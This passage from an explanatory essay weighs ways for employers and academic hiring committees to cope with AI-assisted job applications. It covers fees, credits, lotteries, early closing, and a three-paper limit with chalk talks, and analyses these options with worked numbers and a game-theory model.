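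The main objection to fees is that they select for wealth and need as well as suitability. Suppose applying costs $20, and the chance of the job is worth $40 to each of two equally suitable people. One has savings and pays, but the other has $50 left until the end of the month and would have to go without food to pay, so they don't apply. An unsuitable person may still apply because they badly need work, as with compulsory interviews.

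Qian and Yu cite research on the same problem in public programmes. An ordeal, such as waiting in a queue, can direct help to the right recipients if it burdens others more. But willingness to pay is a poor guide when it doesn't match what the organisation is looking for.

Refunding the fee to everyone who gets an interview would do little to separate stronger applicants from weaker ones. With a $5 fee, someone with a 20% chance of an interview would pay $4 on average, and someone with a 5% chance would pay $4.75, a difference of only 75 cents.

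Credits don't favor wealthier applicants if everyone gets the same number and nobody can buy more. They then work like a cap on applications, except that a site could let people spend several credits on a job they especially want. But many sites would rather sell credits. Freelancer.com's limit is partly a fee, because workers who pay can send more applications.

Charging employers is easier to defend. Wiles proposes a fee of only 10 cents or a dollar for AI-drafted job posts, according to MIT Sloan, and a business that intends to hire would barely notice it.

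### Closing early and drawing lots

An employer that reads only 100 applications could close the vacancy once it has 100. Ben-Gurion University, for example, says in *Open Positions* that it reviews computer scientists' applications on a first-come, first-served basis. If when people apply is unrelated to how good they are, the employer does as well as it would by reading a random 100 out of 300, and the other 200 people don't waste time applying.

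AI has made order of arrival a bad way to select applicants. A program that monitors job boards can apply within minutes, while a person with a full-time job may not see the advertisement until the evening. No one seems to have measured how closing applications early affects the quality of hires. An employer could remove the advantage of speed by accepting applications for a week and then choosing at random which ones to read.

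A lottery can also replace part of the selection itself. Suppose 60 applicants meet the requirements for a job, and the employer can give 20 of them a work-sample test. If it chooses the 20 by their letters, and letters have a validity of 0.10, the shortlisted applicants will be on average 0.11 standard deviations better than a random 20. A lottery would give up only that gain, and none of the 60 would have to write a letter. If letters had a validity of 0.30, the gain would be 0.33 standard deviations, and a lottery would be a poor choice.

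Braverman and Garg, whose work Frankel and Kartik mention, argue that random allocation can make selection more accurate as well as reducing the burden of gaming. With a strict cutoff, a little polishing can turn a rejection into an acceptance. If a better letter only raises the odds slightly, candidates have less reason to polish, and the letters employers receive are more honest.

Lotteries also provide employers with information they otherwise lack, because an employer that fills a few places on each shortlist at random can later compare those people with the ones it chose deliberately. But a lottery gives everyone who enters a chance, so it attracts people who barely qualify and encourages cheats to apply under several names.

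### Limiting what academic hiring committees read

In academic hiring, AI can now help candidates write their research as well as their application letters. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a statement in which a group of theoretical computer scientists recommends that hiring committees consider at most three works of the candidate's choice from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends that committees test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those works, for instance through a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the research at a board.

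Fortnow, a computer scientist, broadly supports the guidelines and doubts that the alternatives would work. If committees judged candidates by their statements about AI use, candidates would word those statements carefully or mislead. Recommendation letters were already inflated, and many now seem to be AI-generated. An AI interview could check whether candidates understand their own research, but Fortnow suspects that departments would be uneasy about using one.

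Limits of this kind already exist. New York University's *Job Openings* asks applicants for computer science posts to submit their three most significant publications or other research products. But it also asks for a CV, so the committee can still count an applicant's other publications. Fortnow once asked candidates to upload a single paper, but isn't sure that someone always read it.

Even a committee that never looks at the full list will reward volume to some extent. Suppose two researchers are equally good, and the quality of their papers varies by luck. One writes six papers and submits the best three, which are on average 0.7 standard deviations better than that researcher's typical paper. The other writes 30 with AI, and the best three are on average 1.7 standard deviations better. Under the limit, researchers no longer benefit from a longer list, but they still benefit from having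 more papers to choose from, which is why the test of understanding matters.

*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* helps to explain why the two guidelines need each other. Candidates in the model choose between studying their field deeply, which guarantees that they pass the department's test, and relying on AI, in which case they pass only by luck. If departments hire people who pass and reject those who fail, deep study is worthwhile when

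share of shallow candidates the test catches × value of the job ≥ extra cost of deep study

Suppose the job is worth 1 to a candidate, and the extra effort of deep study offsets 0.2 of that value for candidates of high potential and 0.4 for those of medium potential. A test that catches 90% of shallow candidates then gives both groups enough reason to study deeply. But if a department values papers so much that it would hire a productive candidate who fails the test, nobody has a reason to study deeply, however accurate the test is. A limit on the number of works addresses this problem by making papers count for less, and a chalk talk makes the test more accurate.

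Departments in the model can also get stuck. If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes the test has done so by luck, so a pass carries no information and the department rejects them all. A candidate who did study would look just like the lucky ones, so it isn't worth studying. One department can't change this alone, because candidates won't change how they spend years of training for a single employer. Departments would have to announce together, in advance, that they will reward understanding. A joint statement is a reasonable start, though it isn't binding.

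In simulations where candidates and departments copy whatever is working for others, high-potential candidates rarely studied deeply when the test caught only half of those who didn't. The simulations also suggest that departments could discount papers too much. When papers counted for very little, departments often ended up hiring people who passed the test and had few papers, and distrusting anyone with many. High-potential candidates, who produce many papers whether or not they study, then had no way to prove that they understood their work. A committee that saw only three papers from each candidate couldn't make this mistake, because it wouldn't know who had written more.

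The model assumes that people never gain understanding by working with AI, which is surely too pessimistic. It also leaves out how a test affects different candidates. Computational Complexity raises the concern that the 20- to 30-minute explanatory video STOC now requires with each paper could disadvantage people who aren't native speakers of English, and a chalk talk carries the same risk.

The July 2026 cutoff also favors researchers who started earlier. Someone who finished a PhD in 2020 can present any number of papers from before the cutoff, while someone who starts research in 2027 can never present more than three.
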